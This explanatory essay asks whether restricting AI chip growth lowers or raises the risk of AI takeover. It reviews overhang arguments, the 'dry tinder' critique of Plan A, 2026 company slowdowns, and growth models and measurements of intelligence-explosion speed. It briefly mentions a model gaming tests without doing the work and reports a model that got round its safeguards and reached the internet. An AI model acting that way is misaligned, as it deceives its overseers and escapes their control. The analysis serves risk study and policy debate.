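# Does restricting compute growth lower or raise the risk of AI takeover?

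## The question, and why it has two opposite answers

Restricting compute growth is one of several proposed ways to slow the development of artificial intelligence. Compute is the processing power of AI chips, used to train AI, run it or test research ideas. People who favour a restriction mostly hope to lower the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against humans' wishes and humans cannot win it back. Slower progress would leave more time to make the systems safe. But governments can abandon a restriction and companies can evade it, and how fast AI then progresses depends on what has built up in the meantime. Some slowdowns could therefore end in a burst of progress that is faster and more dangerous than if there had been no slowdown.

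### What goes into AI progress

To train a model, a company runs an enormous calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers are good. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute for each answer. Everything else that improves AI counts as software. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists better training algorithms, better data, better prompting and better tools for the model to use, and guesses that software accounted for about half of the progress in the five years before the talk. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. This reduction doesn't require any new chips.

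Research on AI software has three inputs: the work of human researchers, chips for experiments, and chips that run AI researchers. On an ordinary day at an AI company, an engineer might suspect that a model would learn mathematics faster if it saw easy problems before hard ones. She tests this by training two small models, one on each ordering, and comparing their scores, which takes chips for experiments. Overnight, a coding model writes and debugs the program for the next day's test, which takes chips that run AI researchers.

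This last use is why compute matters so much here. No company can double its human staff in a week, but a company with AI that can do a researcher's job could run twice as many copies on twice as many chips. It is less certain that the extra copies would help. If every idea has to wait for a trial run, and the chips for trial runs are all busy, adding researchers, human or AI, does not speed up research. This limit is called a compute bottleneck.

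An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress that occurs because AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. In a software intelligence explosion, the improvements come from algorithms, training methods and data, without more chips. This version is more worrying for anyone planning a slowdown, because new algorithms can be copied immediately, while chip factories take years to build. A software intelligence explosion may never happen. Besides scarce compute for experiments, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* names two possible obstacles: good ideas may become harder to find, and each new model needs training from scratch. The talk treats none of these obstacles as decisive and considers a period of dramatically faster progress a real possibility.

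Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It can fail in undramatic ways. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without doing the work. But takeover requires systems that are both misaligned and able to overpower humanity.

The pace of progress matters to this risk because people do not speed up along with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a world where the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives on schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If the century were compressed into a decade, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The paper argues that human decisions would struggle to keep up, not that such a pace would be worse overall than the usual one. That difficulty alone does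 not settle how much likelier takeover becomes, since AI might speed up safety research too.

### Three policies under one name

The terms "slowing AI" and "limiting compute" cover at least three different policies, which differ in what they allow to accumulate. Newspapers and politicians often treat these policies as one.

A compute-growth restriction is a limit on making or installing AI chips, so that the world's stock grows slowly, stays level or shrinks. Unless some other rule slows them, researchers go on improving algorithms and using them on the chips that exist. Know-how accumulates, but most of it is already at work, so the end of the restriction releases no great hidden reserve. Anyone who wants more chips must first make them. (A rule against installing chips that left the factories running would be another matter, since the warehouses would fill.)

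Limits on compute are vulnerable because software spreads. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its July 2026 plan warned that researchers may well find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. A limit on giant data centres would then come too late.

A software pause limits new or more capable AI algorithms, but the stock of chips may still grow. If the rules let researchers look for better algorithms but forbid companies to use the dangerous ones, finished, unused algorithms accumulate too.

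A training-run cap limits the compused compute for a single model, whatever the world's stock of chips.

A company under a cap on the size of training runs can still own any number of chips and use them to serve customers, run experiments or run AI systems that do research. As it adds chips, the gap grows between the largest training run the rules permit and the largest one the company could carry out at short notice.

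Some recent proposals don't fit any of these descriptions exactly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute that AI companies put into their own research and development, rather than data-centre moratoriums or six-month pauses in training. The cap would slow research directly, but it would also leave a large stock of chips serving customers, which companies could switch to research once the cap lapsed.

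### More time, or a faster explosion

The first argument for restriction is that it gives people more time to make AI safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the July 2026 plan, told reporters in Axios' *First look* that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives later, society has more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI will not destroy humanity. Handing alignment work to AI systems helps a great deal, because human specialists are few and slow, but it still matters how long those systems have. Limiting compute slows AI development because it means smaller training runs, fewer experiments and fewer copies of any AI researcher.

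The opposing argument concerns overhang, meaning unused means of progress, in chips or known algorithms, that developers could put to use at once when a restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute, so the restriction it considers is something like a cap on training runs. It argues that such a limit leads to rapid progress later only if two things both happen: the limit ends suddenly, through repeal or evasion, and developers can catch up with where they would have been without it. On this account, progress does not jump if a government lifts its cap in small steps over several years, or if companies merely resume their old rate of progress. In the second case, the delay was purely a gain. AI Impacts also assumes at this point that faster progress is bad for safety, which is plausible.

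Restrictions on compute could end suddenly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points to arms control agreements as examples. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades but were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

The two arguments are compatible because one concerns the years while a deal lasts and the other concerns the weeks after it collapses. A person who accepts both still has to decide which matters more. The table sets out the cases for a deal that pauses software progress while the number of chips grows and for a deal that keeps the number of chips constant while software advances slowly.

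| | The deal holds | The deal fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute grows** | Time for alignment work, with plenty of chips to do it on and to run large models whose reasoning people can read | An explosion on far more chips than it would have had with no deal, with banned algorithms ready for use and more projects able to take part |
| **Compute is held** | Time for alignment work, but on fewer chips, and with more reliance on software methods that may be harder to check | An explosion on roughly the chips that existed when the deal began, though with better software, some of which may have leaked |

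The stock of chips also grows on the default trajectory, which is how AI would develop with no deal to slow it. But any explosion on that trajectory would come early, while the stock is still fairly small. A software pause postpones the explosion while the stock keeps growing. If the pause collapses years later, any explosion that follows would start with more chips than it would have with no deal.

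### The dispute of July 2026

The current argument began with *AI 2040*, a long scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. Most people know it as Plan A, and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments track down nearly all existing AI chips, move them into data centres that each side can inspect, and set a ceiling on AI capabilities, which they raise together. They pause for some years at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. The deal mainly restricts software progress, while the number of chips keeps growing.

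Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, objected to that last feature in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures to study and guide the fire. The dry tinder is the chips and banned algorithms that build up during the deal and would speed an intelligence explosion if the deal failed. He argues that this stockpile makes the deal less stable, because a government or company that cheats could win very quickly, and anyone who fears that a rival will cheat has a reason to go first. He also argues that if the deal does break down, the race that follows will be faster than if there had been no deal.

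Davidson treats this as a reason to restrict compute, although "overhang" has often been used as an argument against slowing down. He objects that Plan A lets compute grow during a pause. He would first ban the construction of new compute and chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through software. One of his reasons is that this approach is easier to reverse. Governments that hold chips level can add more later if software turns out to be the riskier path, but reversing a build-up would mean destroying data centres worth enormous sums.

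Davidson accepts the basic logic of Plan A and only leans towards starting with software. Abundant compute makes it practical to use large models that reason in readable words, which are probably safer than small models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that no person can read. He calls this benefit a big deal. How strong his objection is also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If takeover is nearly certain on the default trajectory, a faster explosion can hardly raise the risk. But if a compute bottleneck would have prevented a software intelligence explosion altogether, the stockpile could create one.

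The AI Futures Project did consider this danger. Plan A includes mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side can destroy the other's new chips if the other breaks the deal. Much of the disagreement is over whether any leader would order the destruction. Another participant in the discussion under the project's announcement shares Davidson's preference for restricting chips, and proposed a "Plan A*" that keeps much of the original but relies on heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and lets algorithms progress.

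### From proposals to company policy

During 2026, slowing down went from something campaigners demanded to something AI companies did, at least for weeks at a time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. That summer, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got round its safeguards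 and reached the internet.

The latest moves came on 30 November, when OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both of Anthropic's measures govern how a company uses its chips without limiting how many it may have.

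In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asks instead for laws that slow progress. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap compute. But he wants to keep export controls on chips, which restrict compute in China while the world's stock keeps growing.

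Other writers give compute limits a larger role. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) lists three kinds of pacing worth preparing: limits on inputs such as compute, safety tests that developers must pass, and direct limits on speed. It warns, however, that companies could game input limits fairly easily. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treated limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, as the most representative form of pacing, and concluded that the United States could probably adopt them without losing its lead over China. If so, a slowdown would not require a treaty, and one country's legislature could start or end it.

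## Models of how compute sets the speed of an intelligence explosion

Davidson's warning about dry tinder depends on how much extra chips would speed up an intelligence explosion. Nobody has observed one, so estimates have to come from models. Most of these models borrow from growth economics, which has long studied how research improves technology and why steady progress seems to need ever more researchers.

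### Researchers and experiments

The models divide the inputs to software research into labour (L), which is the thinking and coding that human or AI researchers do, and compute for experiments (K). Together these produce research effort (R), which improves the software (S).

Once AI does the research, labour depends on chips as well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines a company's effective compute for inference as the quality of its algorithms multiplied by the compute it has for running models. Suppose engineers find a way to run a model with half the compute. Chips that ran a thousand AI researchers can then run two thousand, so L doubles while K stays the same. If the company doubles its chips instead, L and K both double.

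Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) links effort to progress with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here a is a constant that sets the starting speed. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for parallel researchers duplicating or obstructing each other's work. The paper's middle estimate is 0.6, so doubling effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. At the paper's implied value of 0.25, each tenfold improvement in software cuts the pace to a little over half, if effort stays the same.

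### The returns condition

If the stock of chips stays constant and AI does all the research, better software means more AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Forethought defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

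To see why, suppose r is 2. Each time cumulative research work doubles, software efficiency doubles twice, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but four times the workforce finishes it in half the time. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold while the work required still doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 1, the workforce and the required work both double, so each doubling takes the same time and software improves at a steady exponential rate.

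Forethought puts r at about 1.2, barely above the threshold. Its best data come from the research institute Epoch, which studied programs that recognise images. Each doubling of the number of researchers went with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Forethought raises this to 2.8, because a company can spend an efficiency gain on a more capable model, and then to 4, to include improvements that developers make after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for easy gains at new, larger scales of hardware. Finally, it lowers the figure to 1.2 because returns worsen as the field matures.

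Several of these steps are little better than guesses, so the paper uses a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had reached a similar view a few months earlier. It estimated that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months, which seemed faster than the growth in the number of AI researchers.

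### What happens when experiments are scarce

The estimate of r depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If chips became 1 per cent more expensive relative to researchers, a company minimising its costs would raise its ratio of researchers to chips by σ per cent. If σ is above 1, researchers can replace experiments without limit, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments limits research effort however many researchers there are.

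A constant-elasticity function keeps σ the same whatever the mix of inputs. With equal weights on labour and experiments it reads:

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort is the harmonic mean of L and K, which stays close to the smaller input when the two are very unequal. As the elasticity approaches 1, effort approaches the geometric mean, √(LK). The table starts with both inputs at 1 and then changes them.

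| | L | K | Effort at elasticity 0.5 | Effort at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, original chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI researchers, original chips | 10,000 | 1 | about 2 | 100 |
| Human researchers, 100 times the chips | 1 | 100 | about 2 | 10 |
| AI researchers, 100 times the chips | 1,000,000 | 100 | about 200 | 10,000 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the ten thousand times more labour in the second row only doubles effort. Another million researchers would add almost nothing, because effort can never pass 2 while K stays at 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this compute bottleneck among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. As software improves, effort approaches its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. Forethought's simulation assumes an elasticity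 of 1, at which there is no ceiling, so the reliability of its results depends heavily on whether measurements of real AI research support that value.

In the fourth row, a larger stock of chips raises both L and K to a hundred times their values in the second row, and effort also rises a hundredfold at either elasticity. Economists call this constant returns to scale. A company with a hundred times the chips resembles a hundred copies of the old company, each with its own AI researchers and its own machines for testing their ideas. The copies would duplicate some of each other's work, which λ accounts for. A bottleneck can therefore stop self-sustaining acceleration on a given stock of chips, but a larger stock can still raise the pace.

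### Can a stockpile create an explosion?

Davidson makes the stronger claim that a stockpile could create an intelligence explosion that a bottleneck would have prevented. His post for Forethought gives the example of a default trajectory with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, which a failed deal could make much worse.

Read strictly, the claim is false in the simple model, because extra chips can't raise r above 1 by themselves. If a company has m times as many chips, then L and K are both m times as large at any given level of software, and progress is m^λ times as fast. Because that factor is the same at every level of software, the whole sequence of improvements speeds up equally. If each improvement was going to take longer than the one before, it still will.

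Still, progress can be very fast while it is slowing down. If the elasticity is the pessimistic 0.5 and λ and β take Forethought's middle values, having AI take over the research on the original chips doubles research effort. Software progress then runs at only about 1.5 times its pace under human researchers, which is not an explosion. With a hundred times the chips, effort is 200 times the human level and the pace is about 24 times. The pace then falls as ideas get harder to find, but it would not return to the human level until software had become more than 300,000 times as efficient. These figures are an illustration, since Forethought does not combine its exponents with so low an elasticity, but they show how much a stockpile of chips could speed up software progress even if compute severely limits research.

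The third row of the table shows why such a burst would still be due to AI. Human researchers with a hundred times the chips also achieve an effort of only about 2, because they can't think up and run enough good experiments to make good use of the chips. So neither the AI researchers nor the extra chips raise effort much alone. Davidson's claim holds up reasonably well if an intelligence explosion means very rapid progress that occurs because AI does the research. It fails only if the progress must also keep accelerating.

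A stockpile could also raise r itself. Forethought cut its estimate from 3 to 1.7 partly because researchers with fixed hardware would have no new scales to explore. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements in training language models were scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over older methods grew with the amount of compute used. Under a software pause with growing chips, companies would acquire enormous new clusters but could not freely develop the methods that work best on them. If the pause then failed, some easy improvements might remain to be found at scales nobody had explored, and r could start above 1 when it would otherwise have started below. This is conjecture, and according to the same notes, scale dependence can support an argument for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of one's model.

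Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, as Forethought points out. The fixed-chip model also leaves out this effect, which eases the bottleneck, because it assumes that an experiment uses the same number of chips whatever the state of the software. To the extent that the effect continues, a better algorithm raises K as well as L, and progress could accelerate on the original chips even at a low elasticity. Critics of a deal would then have less reason to say that the stockpile caused the explosion, and more reason to worry about how fast the stockpile made it.

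The stockpile would also bring the discoveries closer together. On the default trajectory, AI researchers would use each new batch of chips as it arrived, spreading the discoveries over years. After a failed software pause, they would use the whole stockpile from the start.

### From a year to a day

The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal, and Plan A would intervene shortly before then. Davidson quotes a forecast of chip growth under the plan, taken from one of its supplements. The stock of chips grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (fivefold) from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. After three years of fast growth, the stock at the start of 2033 is about 100 times its size at the start of 2030. One more fast year and six slow ones multiply it by nearly 100 again.

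Davidson combines this with an estimate, which he attributes to the AI Futures Project, that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapses in 2033, compute will have grown tenfold twice, so the explosion runs 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. If it collapses in 2040, compute will have grown tenfold four times, so the explosion runs 625 times as fast, which he rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra compute would take about two weeks if the deal fails in 2033 and 14 hours if it fails in 2040.

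A fivefold increase in speed for each tenfold increase in compute means that speed rises roughly as compute to the power 0.7, because 10^0.7 is about 5. Davidson doesn't state this exponent, but inferring it from his figures makes them easier to compare with other models. Forethought's simulation paper writes its equation in two slightly different ways. If λ applies to all research effort, the exponent is 0.6, and ten times the chips make progress about 4 times as fast. If λ applies only to labour, on the grounds that experiments don't get in each other's way as people do, the exponent is 0.8, and progress is about 6 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's figure is between these two. The similarity of these estimates is only slightly reassuring, because modellers in this small field read and correct each other's work.

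Small differences in the exponent lead to large differences in speed over four orders of magnitude of compute. A participant in the online discussion of the Forethought paper expected progress to be nearly proportional to compute, with ten times the chips giving about eight times the speed. At the other extreme, if a company used all its extra chips for experiments and ran no more AI researchers than before, Forethought's equation would give a factor of only about 2. The table applies each factor to an explosion that would have lasted a year.

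| Speed-up from ten times the chips | Approximate exponent | Duration with 100 times the chips | Duration with 10,000 times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (extra chips only for experiments) | 0.3 | 3 months | 23 days |
| 4x (extra chips also run more AI researchers) | 0.6 | 23 days | 34 hours |
| 5x (the figure Davidson uses) | 0.7 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8x (nearly proportional) | 0.9 | 6 days | 2 hours |

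The assumption that the explosion would take a year with no deal matters just as much. If it would have taken five years, a collapse of the deal in 2033 shortens it to ten or eleven weeks at Davidson's rate, and a collapse in 2040 shortens it to three days. The effect also depends on how long the deal lasts. After a single year of fivefold growth in chips, the explosion is only about three times as fast, so a year shrinks to four months. Whatever one thinks of the figures for later years, a deal that fails early speeds up the explosion far less than one that fails late.

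An exponent below 1 is less encouraging for people who want to restrict compute, because the pace of research changes less than proportionally when the stock of chips grows or shrinks. At an exponent of 0.7, halving the stock makes an explosion take about 1.6 times as long, and making it ten times slower requires a stock about 27 times smaller. In a discussion attached to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimated that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. At the same exponent, its research would be about 11 times slower than theirs was. That is a severe handicap, but it might not cripple a project with years to work.

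### Steps that take time whatever the hardware

One reader of Davidson's post objected to the day-long explosion because some research steps need serial time, meaning they must happen one after another and each takes a certain amount of time. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, having more chips doesn't shorten the wait. More chips let a company try a thousand ideas in that week instead of ten, but the second round of ideas depends on what the first round showed.

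Suppose the year-long explosion includes five rounds of this sort, each of which takes at least a week. Extra chips can't shorten those five weeks, so they speed up only the other eleven months or so. A hundredfold increase in chips makes that part go 25 times as fast, which shortens it to about 13 days and the whole explosion to 48 days. A second hundredfold increase makes it go 625 times as fast as it originally did, which shortens it to half a day but the whole explosion only to about 36 days.

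The five-week figure is invented, and an AI company would have strong reasons to shorten the delay. It could test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising experiments early or, up to a point, spread a training run over more chips. But some of these remedies are untested. To fit a year of research into a day, the AI researchers would have to avoid nearly every delay at once, without time to find out whether their methods worked. The fourteen-hour estimate from the power law assumes that nothing else slows the research, which is almost certainly false.

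Forethought ran a variant of its simulation that includes one of these delays, the time it takes to train each new model from scratch. If research speeds up while training still takes months, training becomes the main source of delay. The variant assumes that developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs. In a typical simulated explosion, software has to double about five times for the pace of research to double. With retraining, it has to double six times, because one doubling is used to halve the length of a training run. This hardly changes the results. But the variant lets training runs shrink indefinitely as long as software keeps improving, so it is more informative about an explosion that takes months than about one that takes hours.

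The objection therefore rules out the most extreme figure, but the general concern remains, because an explosion of five to seven weeks is still much faster than one that takes a year. How much the faster explosion adds to the risk of takeover depends on what people, and the AI systems they trust, could do with the lost months.

### What the simulations give

Forethought's paper is the fullest public attempt to turn these equations into probabilities. It starts when a company deploys AI that can fully automate AI research, which it defines as the ability to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, or 900 times the labour. Even so, the paper's middle estimate is that software progress would be only eight times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, because the number of experiments wouldn't increase and many researchers working in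 parallel would duplicate one another's work.

The simulation then advances one doubling of software at a time. After each doubling, it uses r to calculate how long the next will take, then lowers r slightly, so that r reaches zero when software can improve no further. Forethought guesses that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the starting software. Forethought runs the simulation many times, randomly drawing values for the initial speed-up (between 2 and 32), r (between 0.4 and 3.6), the software limit, and the losses from parallel work.

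In about 60 per cent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happen within one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years of progress do. The same amounts of progress happen within four months in about 40 and 10 per cent of runs. Forethought assumes that compute and software each contributed half of recent progress. Only software improves in the simulation, so three years of overall progress means six years' worth of software progress. Forethought describes the work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers. It is most confident that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years, and that it would not be 30 times as fast unless AI research changed fundamentally.

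All of these odds assume that the stock of chips stays constant after the AI researchers start work, which Forethought calls a conservative assumption. In a comment on the paper, Kokotajlo asked why it left out compute growth, since chips would probably be increasing two- to fourfold a year during the explosion and contribute so much to progress in the paper's own model. According to the reply, compute growth at its usual rate adds about half a year of progress to each year, so a year that would have held four years of progress holds four and a half. Extra chips also speed up software research, and tripling the number of chips might make the explosion two or three times as fast. Even then, perhaps 11 years of progress would fit into a year instead of 10, because progress slows quickly once r falls below 1.

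In Davidson's later simulation, doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast but doesn't change its eventual size, so Forethought's odds can be applied to a shorter period. If a hundredfold stockpile really made research 25 times as fast, the 60 per cent chance of three years' progress within a year would become a 60 per cent chance of the same progress within about two weeks, not counting serial delays. The software would run into the same limits as before. Larger training runs would make the final systems more capable than they would have been on the old chips, but the stockpile's main effect would be to leave less time to react.

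Forethought ran one variant with growing compute, in which AI's contribution to research builds up over five years. In this variant, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. Compute growth can't account for all of the increase, because the variant also uses a higher r and more distant limits to allow for its earlier starting point.

An older model by Davidson treated chips more realistically. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he multiplied physical compute by software efficiency to get "effective compute", and let spending, chip design and software all improve together. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate a fifth of the economy's mental work to being able to automate all of it. A rough calculation that left out AI's help with the research gave eight years. With that help included, the best-guess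 run gave five years, and the median over many runs was about three. He also guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* used newer data from Epoch to raise the model's estimate of growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. Together with another change, this moved the model's central date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to around 2030. The update also concluded that progress from current systems to human-level AI would probably be slow, and that progress from there to superintelligence, the stretch Plan A would interrupt, would probably be fast.

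The AI Futures Project has revised its own model more than once. The *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, started from a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and estimated how long the later stages would take. Its median explosion was faster than about 80 per cent of Forethought's. At the end of 2025, the group replaced it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single model of both timelines and takeoff. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then was lower. In early 2026, the group moved back towards shorter timelines, and Kokotajlo brought his median date for automated coding forward from late 2029. Plan A takes its growth in capabilities from its own takeoff supplement.

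In the 2025 model's three stages, AI automates coding, then research taste (the judgement about which experiments are worth running), and then the intelligence explosion proper begins. Coding labour and experiment compute combine through a constant-elasticity function, as in the table of worked examples. The default value of ρ is −0.155, which gives an elasticity of about 0.87 and makes labour and compute slight complements. With equal weights, ten thousand times the labour would raise effort about 22-fold, compared with 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 100-fold at an elasticity of 1. Adding more labour alone would still run into a ceiling, at nearly 90 times the starting effort.

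The model also has diminishing returns to each input. Ten times as many chips multiplies the contribution of experiments by about 4.5 and that of coding by about 3.2, so the number of useful experiments rises by a factor between the two. Better research taste adds a further gain. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and that an AI's taste improves with the effective compute behind it, so larger training runs yield better judgement as well as more coders. These default values make it plausible, but don't prove, that ten times the chips would give about five times the speed in total.

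METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a reason to treat such results with caution. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. The AI Futures model extrapolates this measure to estimate when coding will be automated. According to METR's note, that date can move from 2028 to 2049 if one changes a single parameter, which sets whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. The criticism is more about when an explosion begins than how compute affects its speed, but it matters for the timing of a deal, because governments that expect automated coding in 2028 would start their pause with a different stock of chips than if they expected it in 2049.

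All these models let software improve on its own once AI does the research. In contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so a software-only explosion can't happen. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this the paper derives that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. A slowdown in chips would then slow capabilities in proportion, including algorithmic progress. Because of its starting assumption, the model can't be used to test whether a software explosion would follow a failed deal. It does support restricting chips over restricting software, because if a government paused work on algorithms while its data centres grew, the added compute would drive the progress it was trying to stop. The notes on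 scale-dependent algorithms also support this, and treat the history of such algorithms as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail if compute growth is unrestricted.

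## Measurements of whether compute limits AI research

A failed deal could create a software intelligence explosion or only speed up one that was already coming. Which of these happens depends on how well researchers' work can replace experiments and how quickly good ideas run out. Modellers have to assume values for both, but several groups have tried to measure them.

### Can researchers replace chips?

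In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu make the first direct estimate of the elasticity of substitution in AI research. They use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations records one company's headcount, typical wage, chip rental price and estimated research compute for one year.

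Their method relies on prices. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to a researcher's time. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. If research needs them in nearly fixed proportions, the price change should have made little difference. For a company that minimises its costs, the constant-elasticity function gives:

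ln(research compute ÷ headcount) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58. At any value above 1, a software explosion would face no compute ceiling.

In their second specification, Whitfill and Wu replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. A method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need experiments at the scale of the model they are about to build. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because training runs have grown so much. Yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that they had no good substitute for it. The estimate of σ in this specification is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically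 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

The two estimates differ because they treat different things as the scarce input, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right. Whitfill and Wu see a case for each. The first, which uses raw compute, has better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

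The second estimate has a serious weakness, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make it badly wrong. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it always equals a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of their second equation. Two observations with equal training compute also have equal research compute, so only differences in headcount are left to explain. The assumption also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the estimate is meant to show how companies trade experiments against researchers.

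The true ratio of experiment compute to final training compute may be very different from the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assume. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by Epoch that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one. An error of this size would matter if the ratio changed as the companies grew, but if it were the same every year, the constant in the equation would absorb it.

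The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 if Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 if they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though chance could explain the difference. The data cover four companies whose wages, chips and training runs all grew together, which makes a precise estimate impossible. The data also end in 2024, before AI did much of the work, so they show how companies combined chips with human researchers.

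### When would a bottleneck start to matter?

Because there is so little evidence from AI itself, critics of the software explosion have used evidence from other industries. Epoch cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, and labour and compute had equal weight, software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many AI researchers were added.

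Davidson's note on compute bottlenecks for Forethought gives reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research than the manufacturing data suggest. Those data typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also show what happens when a factory hires more workers, but not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

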